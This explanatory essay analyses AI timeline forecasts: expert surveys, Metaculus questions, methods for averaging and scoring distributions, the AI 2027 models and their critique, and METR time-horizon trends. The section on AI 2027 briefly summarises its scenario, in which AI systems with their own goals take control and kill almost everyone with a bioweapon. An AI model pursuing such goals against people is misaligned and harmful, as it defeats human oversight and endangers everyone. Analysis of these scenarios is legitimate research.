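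Whether a question fixes the years or the probabilities also has a large effect on forecasts. For high-level machine intelligence, the combined forecast reached 50% after 17 years among people given fixed probabilities and after 34 years among people given fixed years. In the raw answers, the median respondent given fixed probabilities thought the milestone 50% likely within 20 years, while the median answer for 20 years among those given fixed years was 30%. Grace and colleagues found that fixed years produced later dates in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys.

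The two formats produced different curves, which suggests that many respondents had no settled distribution in mind and worked out an answer when asked, influenced by the form of the question. Only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than humans. Adamczewski notes that one could call expert opinion on the subject "undefined or unstable" rather than merely divided.

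Comparing surveys that use the same wording is safer than trusting any one date. The median for tasks moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, and dates moved earlier in both question formats and for both descriptions of the milestone. The 2023 survey added four publication venues to the sample, but respondents from the original two had similar opinions to the full group. Researchers' expectations had therefore changed, though it remains unclear what date they expected.

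Some newer surveys ask for a single range of dates instead of a distribution. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes a survey of 103 AI researchers by the news outlet Cybernews in October 2026. The survey covered recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps create a better version of itself that can continue the process with little human intervention. Of the respondents, 26% thought this already existed, 21% expected it within two years, 35% expected it in three to 25 years, and 3% thought it would never happen. These percentages don't measure how uncertain each respondent was. Because 26% thought recursive self-improvement already existed, respondents also seem to have disagreed about what counts as self-improvement, not just when it would arrive.

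### Averaging probabilities or percentiles

Suppose expert A thinks a milestone is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 10 years, and expert B thinks it is equally likely to arrive at any time between 10 and 50 years from now. One way to combine their forecasts is to average their cumulative probabilities at each date. At 2 years, A's is 20% and B's is 0%, so the average is 10%. At 42 years, A's is 100% and B's is 80%, so the average is 90%. The combined 80% interval therefore runs from 2 to 42 years.

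The alternative is to average the dates at each percentile. A's 10th percentile is 1 year and B's is 14 years, so their average is 7.5 years. Their 90th percentiles, 9 and 46 years, average to 27.5 years.

| | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 1 year | 5 years | 9 years |
| Expert B | 14 years | 30 years | 46 years |
| Averaged probabilities | 2 years | 10 years | 42 years |
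| Averaged percentiles | 7.5 years | 17.5 years | 27.5 years |

Both combinations have a mean of 17.5 years, but one interval is twice as wide as the other. Averaging percentiles produces a uniform distribution from 5 to 30 years, which rules out the next 5 years, to which A gives a 50% chance, and everything after 30 years, to which B gives a 50% chance. Averaging percentiles is reasonable if A and B are making noisy estimates of the same quantity and their errors partly cancel. If they hold rival theories and one of them is right, averaging probabilities is better because it keeps both possibilities. Toby Ord uses this kind of disagreement to argue for wide distributions.

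Averaging years also fails when a few answers are enormous. In the fixed-probabilities format, the median answer for when full automation of labour would be 50% likely was 70 years, but Adamczewski calculates that the mean was about 784,000 years. He therefore preferred to take the median probability at each date, which gives the same curve as taking the median date at each probability. This curve is narrower than one made by averaging probabilities, because a minority with extreme views influences it less.

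Another method averages the logarithms of the odds, which gives more weight to the difference between a small probability and a tiny one. For forecasts of 1% and 10%, the ordinary average is 5.5% and this method gives 3.2%. If the lower forecast falls to 0.1%, the ordinary average falls only to 5.05%, while this method gives 1.0%. The method fails on the AI Impacts data because many respondents answered 0% or 100%, and even one such answer can determine the result regardless of the others.

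Adamczewski also combined the answers about tasks and occupations, giving each set equal weight. In his version, arrival is 20% likely by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He had very little confidence that using the median was an improvement, though it had a large effect on the numbers. He was much more confident that a summary should show how far people disagree. The middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for arrival by 2048. The narrow band around the combined curve in the original paper shows only how precisely the survey measured the average opinion.

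### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed the same panel repeatedly since June 2025. Its members include AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, so called for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. In the first three rounds, experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and explained their forecasts in writing, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

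The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from April and May 2026 about an AI that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. The AI had to be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The median expert thought it 80% likely that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such an AI existed. If that happened, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

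The conditional dates leave out every future in which the panel doesn't reach agreement before 2100. Multiplying by 80% puts those futures back:

| By | If agreement comes before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall median is the date at which the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, roughly 2057 if the probability between 2050 and 2065 is spread evenly. This is an approximation, because the median answers to separate questions may not match any one expert's views. The conditional forecast looks fairly symmetric, with quartiles 11 years before and 15 years after the median. But the overall forecast has no 90th percentile before 2100, and these answers aren't enough to tell how the remaining 20% is split between later dates and "never".

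The question also concerns what the panel will say, so a member who expects the AI to arrive in 2045 and the panel to agree in 2050 that it has arrived should answer 2050. The same distinction had led critics to complain about a result from an earlier round, which the institute then reworded, according to an update to a forum discussion of *Introducing LEAP*. The average expert had predicted that 23% of the panel would say that a rapid scenario came closest to reality, not that rapid progress by 2030 had a 23% probability.

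The panel's date is later than the 2042 date in the newest AI Impacts survey, even though the panel's milestone excludes physical work and is easier in that respect. The need for agreement may explain some of the difference, and the two groups also contain different people. The difference is another reason not to treat either date as the settled view of experts.

Shorter-range forecasts can be checked sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute asked people to forecast the longest time horizon, at an 80% success rate, that METR would measure by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a time horizon of 3.1 hours. This passed the public's median with more than seven months left, and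 a further rise of about 10% would pass the experts'. The survey closed on 11 May, so some people may have answered after seeing this result.

An earlier forecast by superforecasters was much too low. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* reports that they gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI won gold in July 2025. The page is on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would be lethal. Evidently, a good record on geopolitical questions does not guarantee good forecasts of AI.

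A forecast is more useful if the forecasters also say what would change it. *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) reports METR's pilot with the institute, in which 8 experts and 10 superforecasters predicted how much progress would accelerate under several hypothetical conditions. Questions like these can show whether two people disagree about how capable AI will become or about what would follow from that.

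### Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anyone can publish forecasts and revise them at any time. Its question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) lets each user spread probability over dates by adjusting the weights of different parts of a curve, and displays the resulting median and quartiles. The range ends in December 2199, but users can leave some probability beyond that. The site combines the users' distributions into a community forecast.

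The system in this question must pass a Turing test, have robotic abilities, and do well on MMLU and APPS, which test academic knowledge and programming. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, cautions that a system could meet these criteria and still not work independently enough to replace human workers. Unlike this system, an automated coder wouldn't need robotic abilities.

A separate question concerns "weakly general" AI. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, a single system must, among other things, solve the mathematics section of the American SAT exam from images, explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, and explain how it works.

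The median for general AI moved sixteen years earlier between 2021 and 2023. It has since gone back and forth.

| When | Median for general AI | Middle half of the forecast | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2049 | – | If Anyone Builds It |
| 2022 | 2037 | – | If Anyone Builds It |
| 2023 | 2033 | – | If Anyone Builds It |
| About December 2024 | January 2032 | July 2027 to April 2043 | Metaculus |
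| Early 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 | Metaculus |
| March 2026 | September 2032 | – | Longterm Wiki |
| October 2026 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 | Metaculus |

The median in October 2026 was only seven months later than in early 2025, but the lower quartile had moved 17 months later and the upper quartile 18 months earlier. The passage of time alone can explain why the lower quartile moved later, since the earliest dates passed without the milestone being reached, but it can't explain the change in the upper quartile. Either forecasters had found new reasons to doubt the late dates, or different people were forecasting. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) points out that a combined forecast can move entirely because different people contribute to it. The number of forecasters on this question grew from about 1,400 to 1,900 between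 December 2024 and October 2026. However, the individual forecasters tracked in the article followed a similar pattern, mostly moving their forecasts later during 2025 and earlier in the first months of 2026.

The forecast for weakly general AI has also varied widely. The Decoder reported that the median had moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year. The question was still open after January 2026 passed. By the time the median for general AI was July 2032, the median for weakly general AI was October 2027. On 26 October 2026, Metaculus showed a median of 3 September 2027, with quartiles of 23 September 2026 and 1 November 2029.

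That lower quartile was a month in the past, so more than a quarter of the probability was on dates that had already passed. Some users may think an existing system qualifies and that the question will eventually resolve to an earlier date. Others may not have updated their old forecasts. If old forecasts were the only cause, conditioning on no qualifying system having arrived yet would move the median to about October 2028.

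### Scoring a distribution

A forecast's logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to what happened. For a yes-or-no event, a forecaster who gave the outcome 50% scores −0.69. The superforecasters' 2.3% for the Olympiad gold scores −3.77. The best possible score is zero, and a forecaster who gave the outcome 0% scores minus infinity.

The rule rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes an event has probability $p$ but reports $q$, the expected score is

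$$p\ln q + (1-p)\ln(1-q)$$

This is highest when $q=p$, so neither exaggerating nor hedging helps. For a forecast of a date, the score is the logarithm of the probability density (probability per year) at the date the milestone arrives. The next table shows the scores for experts A and B and for the two ways of combining their forecasts.

| Milestone arrives after | Expert A | Expert B | Averaged probabilities | Averaged percentiles |
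|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years | −2.3 | −∞ | −3.0 | −3.2 |
| 20 years | −∞ | −3.7 | −4.4 | −3.2 |
| 40 years | −∞ | −3.7 | −4.4 | −∞ |

The averaged probabilities never score more than 0.69 below the better expert, because the combined density is always at least half of that expert's. The averaged percentiles do better if the milestone arrives after 20 years, which neither expert considered especially likely, but they fail completely if it takes 40. A wide distribution loses some points when a narrower one turns out to be right, but avoids a much larger loss when the narrower one turns out to be wrong.

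A single arrival date is weak evidence of who forecasts well. Suppose two forecasters give lognormal distributions with a sigma of 1, one with a median of 5 years and the other with a median of 10. If the milestone arrives after 7 years, their densities at that date differ by less than 1%, so the result hardly favours either. If it arrives after 3 years, the forecaster with the 5-year median gave that date only 1.8 times as much density as the other did. Someone who initially trusted both equally should then put a 64% probability on that forecaster's distribution being the better one.

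Each year that passes without the milestone provides some evidence, because forecasters can be scored on the probability they gave to it not happening by then. But these years are not independent tests, since one mistaken belief about how hard the problem is affects the forecast for every year. Forecasters can also be scored on many smaller predictions, such as benchmark results or the dated claims in *AI 2027*. However, these predictions often succeed or fail together when progress is faster than expected, and someone who predicts next year's benchmarks well may still be wrong about when AI can take over research.

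## AI 2027: a most likely year read as a prediction

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published its best-known forecast, *AI 2027*, in the form of a story. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI the year before, led the project and wrote the story with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their drafts to make them more engaging. Supplements on the website give the forecasts behind the story, including two models of when superhuman coders (SC) would arrive.

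In the story, AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. By early 2026, they make AI software progress 1.5 times as fast as with human researchers alone. They can do nearly all coding by early 2027, when China steals the leading American model. AI then accelerates the research that improves it, and superintelligence arrives by early 2028. In the ending the authors thought more likely, both countries keep racing and hand control to AI systems with their own goals, and these systems kill almost everyone with a bioweapon in 2030. In the other ending, the leading American company slows down for a few months and switches to a safer design, which works.

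### Why the authors chose 2027

When Lifland wrote the first draft in early 2024, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median for AGI. By the time they published, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, and 2027 was only his mode. The other authors had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, which Alexander wrote for the launch, explains that they kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's mode and changing it would have been annoying. It suggests treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", or roughly a 1 in 5 chance that progress would be at least that fast.

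In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an August 2026 episode of AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research, Lifland defended the level of detail in AI 2027. A concrete story lets readers identify the step they disagree with, but any particular detail is unlikely to come true. He gave the AI's goals in the story a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. Choosing the most likely event at every step doesn't solve this problem, because it makes the story too uneventful. If a major shock has a 3% chance each month, the most likely outcome in any month is no shock, but there is a 67% chance of at least one in three years.

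The forecasts behind the story were much less definite about the year. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) published their own estimates next to those of three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch.

| Forecast for SC, April 2025 | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, time-horizon model | August 2027 | 2027 | – |
| Median, benchmarks-and-gaps model | December 2028 | October 2027 | January 2032 |
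| Median, all things considered | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |
| 80% interval, all things considered | 2026 to after 2050 | 2026 to 2040 | 2027 to after 2050 |

Lifland's two models had modes of 2026 and 2027, so even his most likely year depended on the model. He set his final median later than either model's because he thought the models might rest on confused reasoning or leave out something important, and because other methods mostly gave later dates. He then added a year to get his AGI median of 2031.

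### Extending the time horizon

The simpler model starts from a time horizon of 15 minutes, the 80% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was the leading AI on METR's tasks in March 2025. Its forecast depends on how long the horizon must become before an AI qualifies as a superhuman coder (SC), and how quickly the horizon will reach that length.

Lifland thought an AI able to do six months of real programming work would be enough. But METR's tasks have clearer instructions and feedback than real work, and the people METR timed were less skilled than the best engineers and knew less about the code. He therefore raised the requirement on METR's scale to 10 years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic chose 1.5 months, with an interval from 16 hours to 4,000 hours. These figures are in working time, so a year is 2,000 hours.

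The horizon had doubled about every 7 months since 2019 and every 3.5 months since 2024. Both forecasters chose 4.5 months as the current doubling time, with an 80% interval from 2.5 to 9 months. Lifland gave a 45% probability to the doubling time staying constant, 45% to each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before, and 10% to each taking 10% more. Jurkovic gave the same three cases 50%, 40% and 10%.

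The simulation adds a median of 4 months for the AI to become fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about a month because companies have better models internally than they have released. It also shortens the wait to account for AI's growing contribution to research. Lifland estimated that an SC would make algorithmic progress 8.5 times as fast, and Jurkovic 5.5 times. In the model, half of AI progress came from algorithms and half from computation, so total progress would accelerate by less.

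### How superexponential growth compresses the dates

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time, the second takes 4.05 months and the third 3.65. The first $n$ doublings take

$$45\,(1-0.9^n)\ \text{months}$$

This total never reaches 45 months, however large $n$ becomes. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 45 months, and the horizon $t$ months after the start is

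$$H(t)=H_0\left(1-\frac{t}{45}\right)^{-6.58}$$

where $H_0$ is the initial horizon of 15 minutes. This becomes infinite in December 2028, before counting any acceleration from AI's help with research.

Eleven doublings bring the horizon to about 500 hours, or three working months. They take 31 months on this curve instead of 49.5 at a constant rate. Fourteen doublings take 35 months instead of 63, so the last three add 4 months instead of 13.5. The next table applies the same calculation to the two forecasters' targets and the ends of their ranges.

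| Horizon required for SC | Doublings from 15 minutes | Each 10% shorter | Constant 4.5 months | Each 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours (Jurkovic, low) | 6.0 | 21 months | 27 months | 35 months |
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic, median) | 9.9 | 29 months | 45 months | 71 months |
| 4,000 hours (Jurkovic, high) | 14.0 | 35 months | 63 months | 126 months |
| 10 years (Lifland, median) | 16.3 | 37 months | 73 months | 168 months |
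| 1,200 years (Lifland, high) | 23.2 | 41 months | 104 months | 365 months |

Lifland's median target is 83 times as long as Jurkovic's. If doublings come at a constant rate, this difference moves the forecast date by 29 months, but if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, it moves the date by less than 8. Under the second assumption, the dates therefore reflect little of the forecasters' disagreement about what an SC must be able to do, which is among the least certain inputs. The dates depend much more on the first doubling time and the rate of shortening. If each doubling took only 5% less time than the last, the horizon would become infinite after 90 months instead of 45.

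The same arithmetic gives the distribution an early peak, because the superexponential runs cluster in the first few years while the constant and slowing runs spread over decades. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*, a blog post about the model, notes that Lifland's and Jurkovic's distributions both peaked around 2027 despite major disagreements about the inputs. This agreement is weak evidence for 2027, because both forecasters had given a large probability to the same superexponential curve.

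### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland put much more weight on the second model. It begins when AI scores about as well on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, as the best human could in eight hours. It then adds up the time needed to overcome the remaining differences between those tasks and real work. The table gives the median estimates in months, at the pace of AI progress in 2024.

| Gap after RE-Bench | Lifland (80% interval) | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
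|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 (2 to 144) | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 (0.5 to 18) | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made tests | 6 (0.8 to 45) | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 (0.5 to 4) | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialised company work | 1.7 (0.5 to 6) | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 (1 to 48) | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 (1 to 30) | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

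FutureSearch disagreed most with the other forecasters about work without ready-made tests. AI agents on RE-Bench checked their score 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts, so a good result might depend on feedback that real projects don't provide. Lifland was also unsure about this gap, and his interval extends 39 months above his median but only about 5 below it. Most of the intervals for the other gaps are similarly lopsided. The simulation also assumes that the gaps are correlated, so if one is hard, the others probably are too. This makes very early and very late totals more likely than if the gaps were independent, and contributes to the long tail.

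Superexponential growth matters less here, because the part of the model that uses time horizons covers only about five doublings. At Lifland's median of 3 months per doubling, these take 15 months at a constant rate and about 12 if each takes 10% less time than the one before. But most of the other gaps have little data behind them. The professional forecasters' median was more than three years later than Lifland's, even though they used the same structure.

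### titotal's critique

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of both models. The first objection was that, at the central doubling time, the superexponential curve reaches infinity within 45 months from any starting horizon, so it passes any target before then, even a trillion years. If Claude had started with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, reaching Jurkovic's target on this curve would take 36 more doublings but only 15 more months. The curve could still be a useful approximation over a limited range, but the forecasters had no data showing where it would stop working.

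The critique also found that the models' central curves fitted METR's past results poorly. When titotal ran the formula for AI's contribution to research backwards in time, it implied that AI progress in 2025 was about two-thirds faster than in 2022. Jurkovic himself estimated that AI tools had made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster. A graph shown to the public also appeared to show the model's prediction following METR's data, but the model had not produced that curve.

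The third objection was about uncertainty. The simulation varied the first doubling time but fixed the starting horizon at 15 minutes and the shortening of each successive doubling at 10%. When titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers, both matched it about equally well. One reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other predicted a horizon of a few months. The 11 data points were too few to show which curve was right.

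The last major objection was that the researchers had fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores, and the curve predicted mastery in 2026, but they then used their own estimates in the simulation. Lifland's 80% interval for mastery ran from September 2025 to January 2031.

### The reply and the corrections

Lifland had already revised both models in May, after criticism from another reader, Peter Johnson. The biggest change, accounting better for diminishing returns to research, moved the time-horizon model's median 13 months later. He also let superexponential growth begin partway through a run and varied how quickly the doublings shortened. According to Lifland and Jurkovic, his revised medians were February 2029 for the time-horizon model and March 2030 for benchmarks and gaps. The time-horizon model's median had moved 18 months later, but its most likely year had moved only from 2026 to 2027.

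In their first reply to titotal, Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed that the public graph did not represent the model well and that the RE-Bench stage might be unnecessary. They also dropped an argument for superexponential growth that relied on companies releasing models sooner after training. titotal had pointed out that earlier releases would make progress look faster than it was. They paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes.

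But they defended the approach, arguing that a forecast has to include important factors even when data on them is scarce, and that leaving out superexponential growth would itself be a judgement. Lifland said that the revised models still gave about a 25% to 40% chance of an SC by the end of 2027, and above 10% even if one ruled out any superexponential trend apart from AI's help with research. A longer response from December 2025, AI Futures Notes' *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, argues that the alternative to a model is "vibes", and that vibes combined with a model are better than vibes alone. It compares the work to wargaming an invasion of Taiwan, which can prepare people for a war without predicting how it would go.

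This is a good defence of taking 2027 seriously but a weaker one of the early peak, which depended heavily on a 10% rate that the authors called fairly arbitrary. A model's transparency does not make its output more accurate, though here it allowed outsiders to find the mistakes.

The authors added more corrections in December 2025, including one to a bug in the calculation of AI's contribution to research. They had meant to interpolate only the extra speed from AI, but the code interpolated the whole speed factor. If AI makes algorithmic progress 1.1 times as fast today and 8.5 times as fast when an SC arrives, the intended method interpolates from 0.1 to 7.5 and gives a factor of 1.87 at the halfway point, while the code gave 3.06. Total progress at that point was therefore about twice its 2024 pace instead of 1.4 times. The bug had moved the model's median for SC by about nine months.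 It also explains much of titotal's result for 2022, because it let the factor fall below 1 in earlier years, which the intended method would not have done.

Lifland also found a mistake in his reasoning about how long an SC would take to become cheap and fast. His median had been 6.9 months (about 0.6 years), but corrected calculations gave 0.7 years from one data source and 1.9 years from another.

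### Why time horizons might accelerate

The main argument for superexponential growth is that going from a one-year horizon to a hundred thousand years might take fewer new skills than going from one second to one day, though both multiply the horizon by a similar factor. According to AI Futures Project, people manage long projects by breaking them into stages, noticing mistakes and learning new skills as they need them. Someone who can do this for a year already has most of the skills a much longer project requires.

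An AI may not learn these skills the way a person does. Companies can train an AI on billions of short tasks but not on billions of year-long projects. If each longer time horizon requires a lot of training on tasks of that length, the doublings could slow down, which was one reason the forecasting model included some probability of slower growth.

The argument also doesn't establish how large the effect is. Under the 10% rule, going from one-month to two-month tasks takes 63% as long as going from one-day to two-day tasks. Lifland told AXRP that he had estimated how hard various jumps would be without knowing what curve his answers implied, and then fitted the curve to them as well as he could. This made it harder for him to choose a rate to get a date he liked, but the rate still came mainly from his intuition.

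He also argues that the time horizon must eventually become infinite, because an AI that is better than the best human at every task, however long, should succeed at nearly all of them. Growth at a constant rate never reaches infinity, so the growth rate would have to increase at some point.

METR's curve shows how this could happen. Suppose an AI completes 95% of one-minute tasks. With a steepness $\beta$ of 1, its 80% horizon is just under 5 minutes. If success falls less steeply as tasks get longer, so that $\beta$ is 0.5, the horizon is 23 minutes, and at 0.25 it is 8.5 hours. Each halving of $\beta$ squares the number of minutes, and the horizon becomes infinite when long tasks are no harder for the AI than short ones. Lifland expects the curve to flatten in this way, but when he recorded the interview, he thought it probably hadn't started to.

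An AI could surpass humans and still have a finite horizon, because METR measures how often the AI succeeds, not whether it beats a person. METR also takes its human times only from successful attempts. Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, imagined tasks that one person in 10,000 can complete in an hour and an AI completes 30% of the time. The AI would be much better than people at these tasks, but its 30% success rate would still put them beyond its 50% horizon. Lifland preferred to define a task's length as the time a typical qualified person would need, given unlimited time to try. That definition makes an infinite horizon more plausible, but it doesn't quite match what METR measures.

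Even if the horizon does become infinite one day, the argument doesn't establish when. Growth could continue at a constant rate for ten years before accelerating. Lifland said the method's two biggest limitations were the difficulty of setting the curve's shape and disagreement about how capable a superhuman coder would need to be.

The faster growth since 2024 provides some support for superexponential growth, but it involves few models and could also reflect a permanent move to a faster constant rate, or a one-time gain from training AI to carry out long sequences of actions. Johnson added that using this evidence to justify superexponential growth risks counting it twice, since the model separately assumes that AI is already accelerating research. The past data is therefore compatible with the assumption but gives little reason to prefer 10% to 5% or to a constant rate.

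### How newspapers reported a delay

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced these models with a new one that predicted full coding automation about three to five years later than they had. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), much of the difference came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding. Newspapers then reported that the forecasters had delayed their prediction. *The Guardian* said in its headline that a leading expert had pushed back the date for AI's "possible destruction of humanity".

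AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), a blog post published in January 2026, objected that several articles implied the group had been confident in the 2027 date. Some had compared the old mode (most likely year), 2027, with Kokotajlo's new median or with the new model's output when every input was set to its median. Several had also attributed the date displayed on the model's website to Kokotajlo, although the site stated that it was based on Lifland's inputs.

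A date calculated from median inputs can differ from the median date, so the articles compared two different summaries. In Lifland's table of gaps, the medians add up to 42.5 months, but the median of the simulated totals would be longer because very long gaps add more time than very short ones save.

Comparing the old and new medians still shows a delay. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035. If a year without a month means the middle of that year, these are delays of about two and a half and three and a half years. Comparing Kokotajlo's old mode with his new median makes his delay look a year longer. The newspapers were right that the authors now expected AGI later, but wrong about the length of the delay and what the authors had originally believed.

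The authors accepted some responsibility because they had not prominently displayed their old medians or their new mode. They changed the website to show Kokotajlo's inputs by default and added a paragraph about their uncertainty to the foreword of *AI 2027*. The main text of *Beyond The Last Horizon* had earlier added to the confusion by calling 2027 "our best guess" for superhuman coders, while a footnote gave Lifland's median as December 2028. Most readers would take a best guess to be the date the authors expected, especially when the year was also in the title of *AI 2027*.

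### The scenario's pace

Kokotajlo judged in November 2025 that events were moving "somewhat slower" than in the scenario. His median was then around 2030.

The following spring gave a rough check on the assumption about time horizons. Starting from 15 minutes in March 2025 and ignoring AI's help with research, the superexponential curve reaches an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours around May 2026, and the constant-rate curve reaches it around July. METR reported a 3.1-hour horizon for the Mythos preview on 8 May. The previous record was 1.5 hours, which both curves had passed by early March, so progress had looked late until this one model made it look on time. The curves reach 3.1 hours only about two months apart, much less than METR's measurement error, so the result could not show which was right.

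The scenario's claim that AI would make software progress 1.5 times as fast by early 2026 is harder to check, because nobody can observe how fast the same researchers would have worked without AI.

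## The AI Futures Model and METR's simpler alternative

The AI Futures Model, which replaced the models behind *AI 2027* in December 2025, still starts from METR's time horizon but also tracks the computing power and labour that produce AI progress. Two months later, Thomas Kwa of METR, who was first author on the paper that introduced the time horizon, published a much smaller model that doesn't use that measure. The two models have similar medians in the early 2030s but very different tails.

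### From a time horizon to an automated coder

The AI Futures Project uses a thought experiment to define the automated coder (AC) precisely enough for the model. A future AI is an AC if a leading company in the present could give it 5% of the company's computing power, remove all the human programmers, and still progress as fast as it would with those programmers and no AI. The project's median estimate was that an AC needs a horizon of about 125 years of human work.

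METR plots the horizon against calendar time, but the AI Futures Model plots it against effective compute, so the trend slows if companies expand their computing power less quickly. If computing power grows 2.6-fold a year and better algorithms contribute another factor of 5, the rates Kwa later assumed for January 2026, effective compute grows 13-fold a year. If the horizon doubles every 131 days at that rate, each doubling takes about 2.5 times as much effective compute. If growth in computing power then fell to 1.25-fold a year and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the horizon would double every 183 days. Algorithmic progress would probably slow too, because researchers need computing power for their experiments.

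The authors expect limits on chip production, investment, recruitment and energy to slow the trend in this way. They also assume, as a rule of thumb, that a trend will last about as long as it has lasted so far. METR's trend began in 2019, so in late 2025 this rule supported extending it to about 2032. Some of their simulated runs continue past 2050, and they acknowledge that the model is more likely to diverge from reality the further ahead it runs.

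AI's help with research bends the trend upward. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of coding tasks, which gives the company more coding labour. Extra coders have diminishing returns, so the model assumes that coding speed grows with roughly the square root of their number. Four times as many coders produce code about twice as fast. The authors estimated that AI already helped as much as having 1.8 times as many coders, which makes coding about 1.3 times as fast. Faster coding allows more experiments, within the limits of available computing power. Those experiments improve the algorithms, which raises effective compute and lets AI do more of the coding. But each improvement makes the next one harder to find, so the cycle doesn't necessarily speed up.

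The AI Futures Model also projects superexponential growth in the horizon itself, for the reasons given in *AI 2027*. A parameter called the doubling difficulty growth factor controls this. When it is 1, every doubling of the horizon takes the same proportional increase in effective compute, and when it is below 1, each doubling takes a smaller proportional increase than the last.

A Monte Carlo simulation then varies the model's 33 parameters. With Lifland's ranges, the median date for AC was late 2030 and the 90th percentile was 2062. Even before anyone adjusts them, the results have a long tail, because a run can combine a very long required horizon with doublings that never get easier, which leaves it far from AC when growth in computing power slows.

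### METR's doubling times

METR (2026) measured the time horizon again in January 2026, with 228 tasks instead of 170. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about seven months, but the more recent growth looked faster. The last column of the table uses each new rate to extrapolate from Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes at the end of 2025 to a horizon of 125 working years of 2,000 hours each, which takes 15.5 doublings.

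| Trend since | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks | Horizon reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 2034 |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 2031 |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 2029 |

Changing only the trend's starting year moves the forecast date by about five years. The AI Futures Model uses 80% horizons, which are shorter, so its forecast requires more doublings and is even more sensitive to how fast they occur.

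Whether the fast pace since 2024 will last depends on what caused it. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* attributes it to reinforcement learning, which trains an AI by rewarding successful attempts. Companies could increase spending on this very quickly while it was a small part of their budgets, but not once it makes up much of their total computing, so the post predicts slower growth from 2026 or 2027. Kokotajlo also leaned towards this explanation in December 2025, noting that progress had sped up on other benchmarks too, including ones where nobody expects superexponential growth.

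METR found that exponential growth fitted its data on models released up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic curve, which, like the superexponential curves, reaches infinity at a finite date. The comparison leaves out later models such as GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, so it doesn't rule out a more recent acceleration.

Multiplying task length by the same factor may also add more difficulty at some lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR's estimates for leading models rose from 3.5 minutes for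 an early GPT-4 to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so some of the growth since 2023 came from crossing this easy stretch. A forecaster who extends that growth to 125 years assumes that no equally hard stretch lies ahead.

### Where METR's tasks stop working

The original tasks are too short to measure the strongest models well. In the January version, only 31 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and none would take more than 30 hours. METR had timed people on just 5 of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. When METR added the Mythos preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

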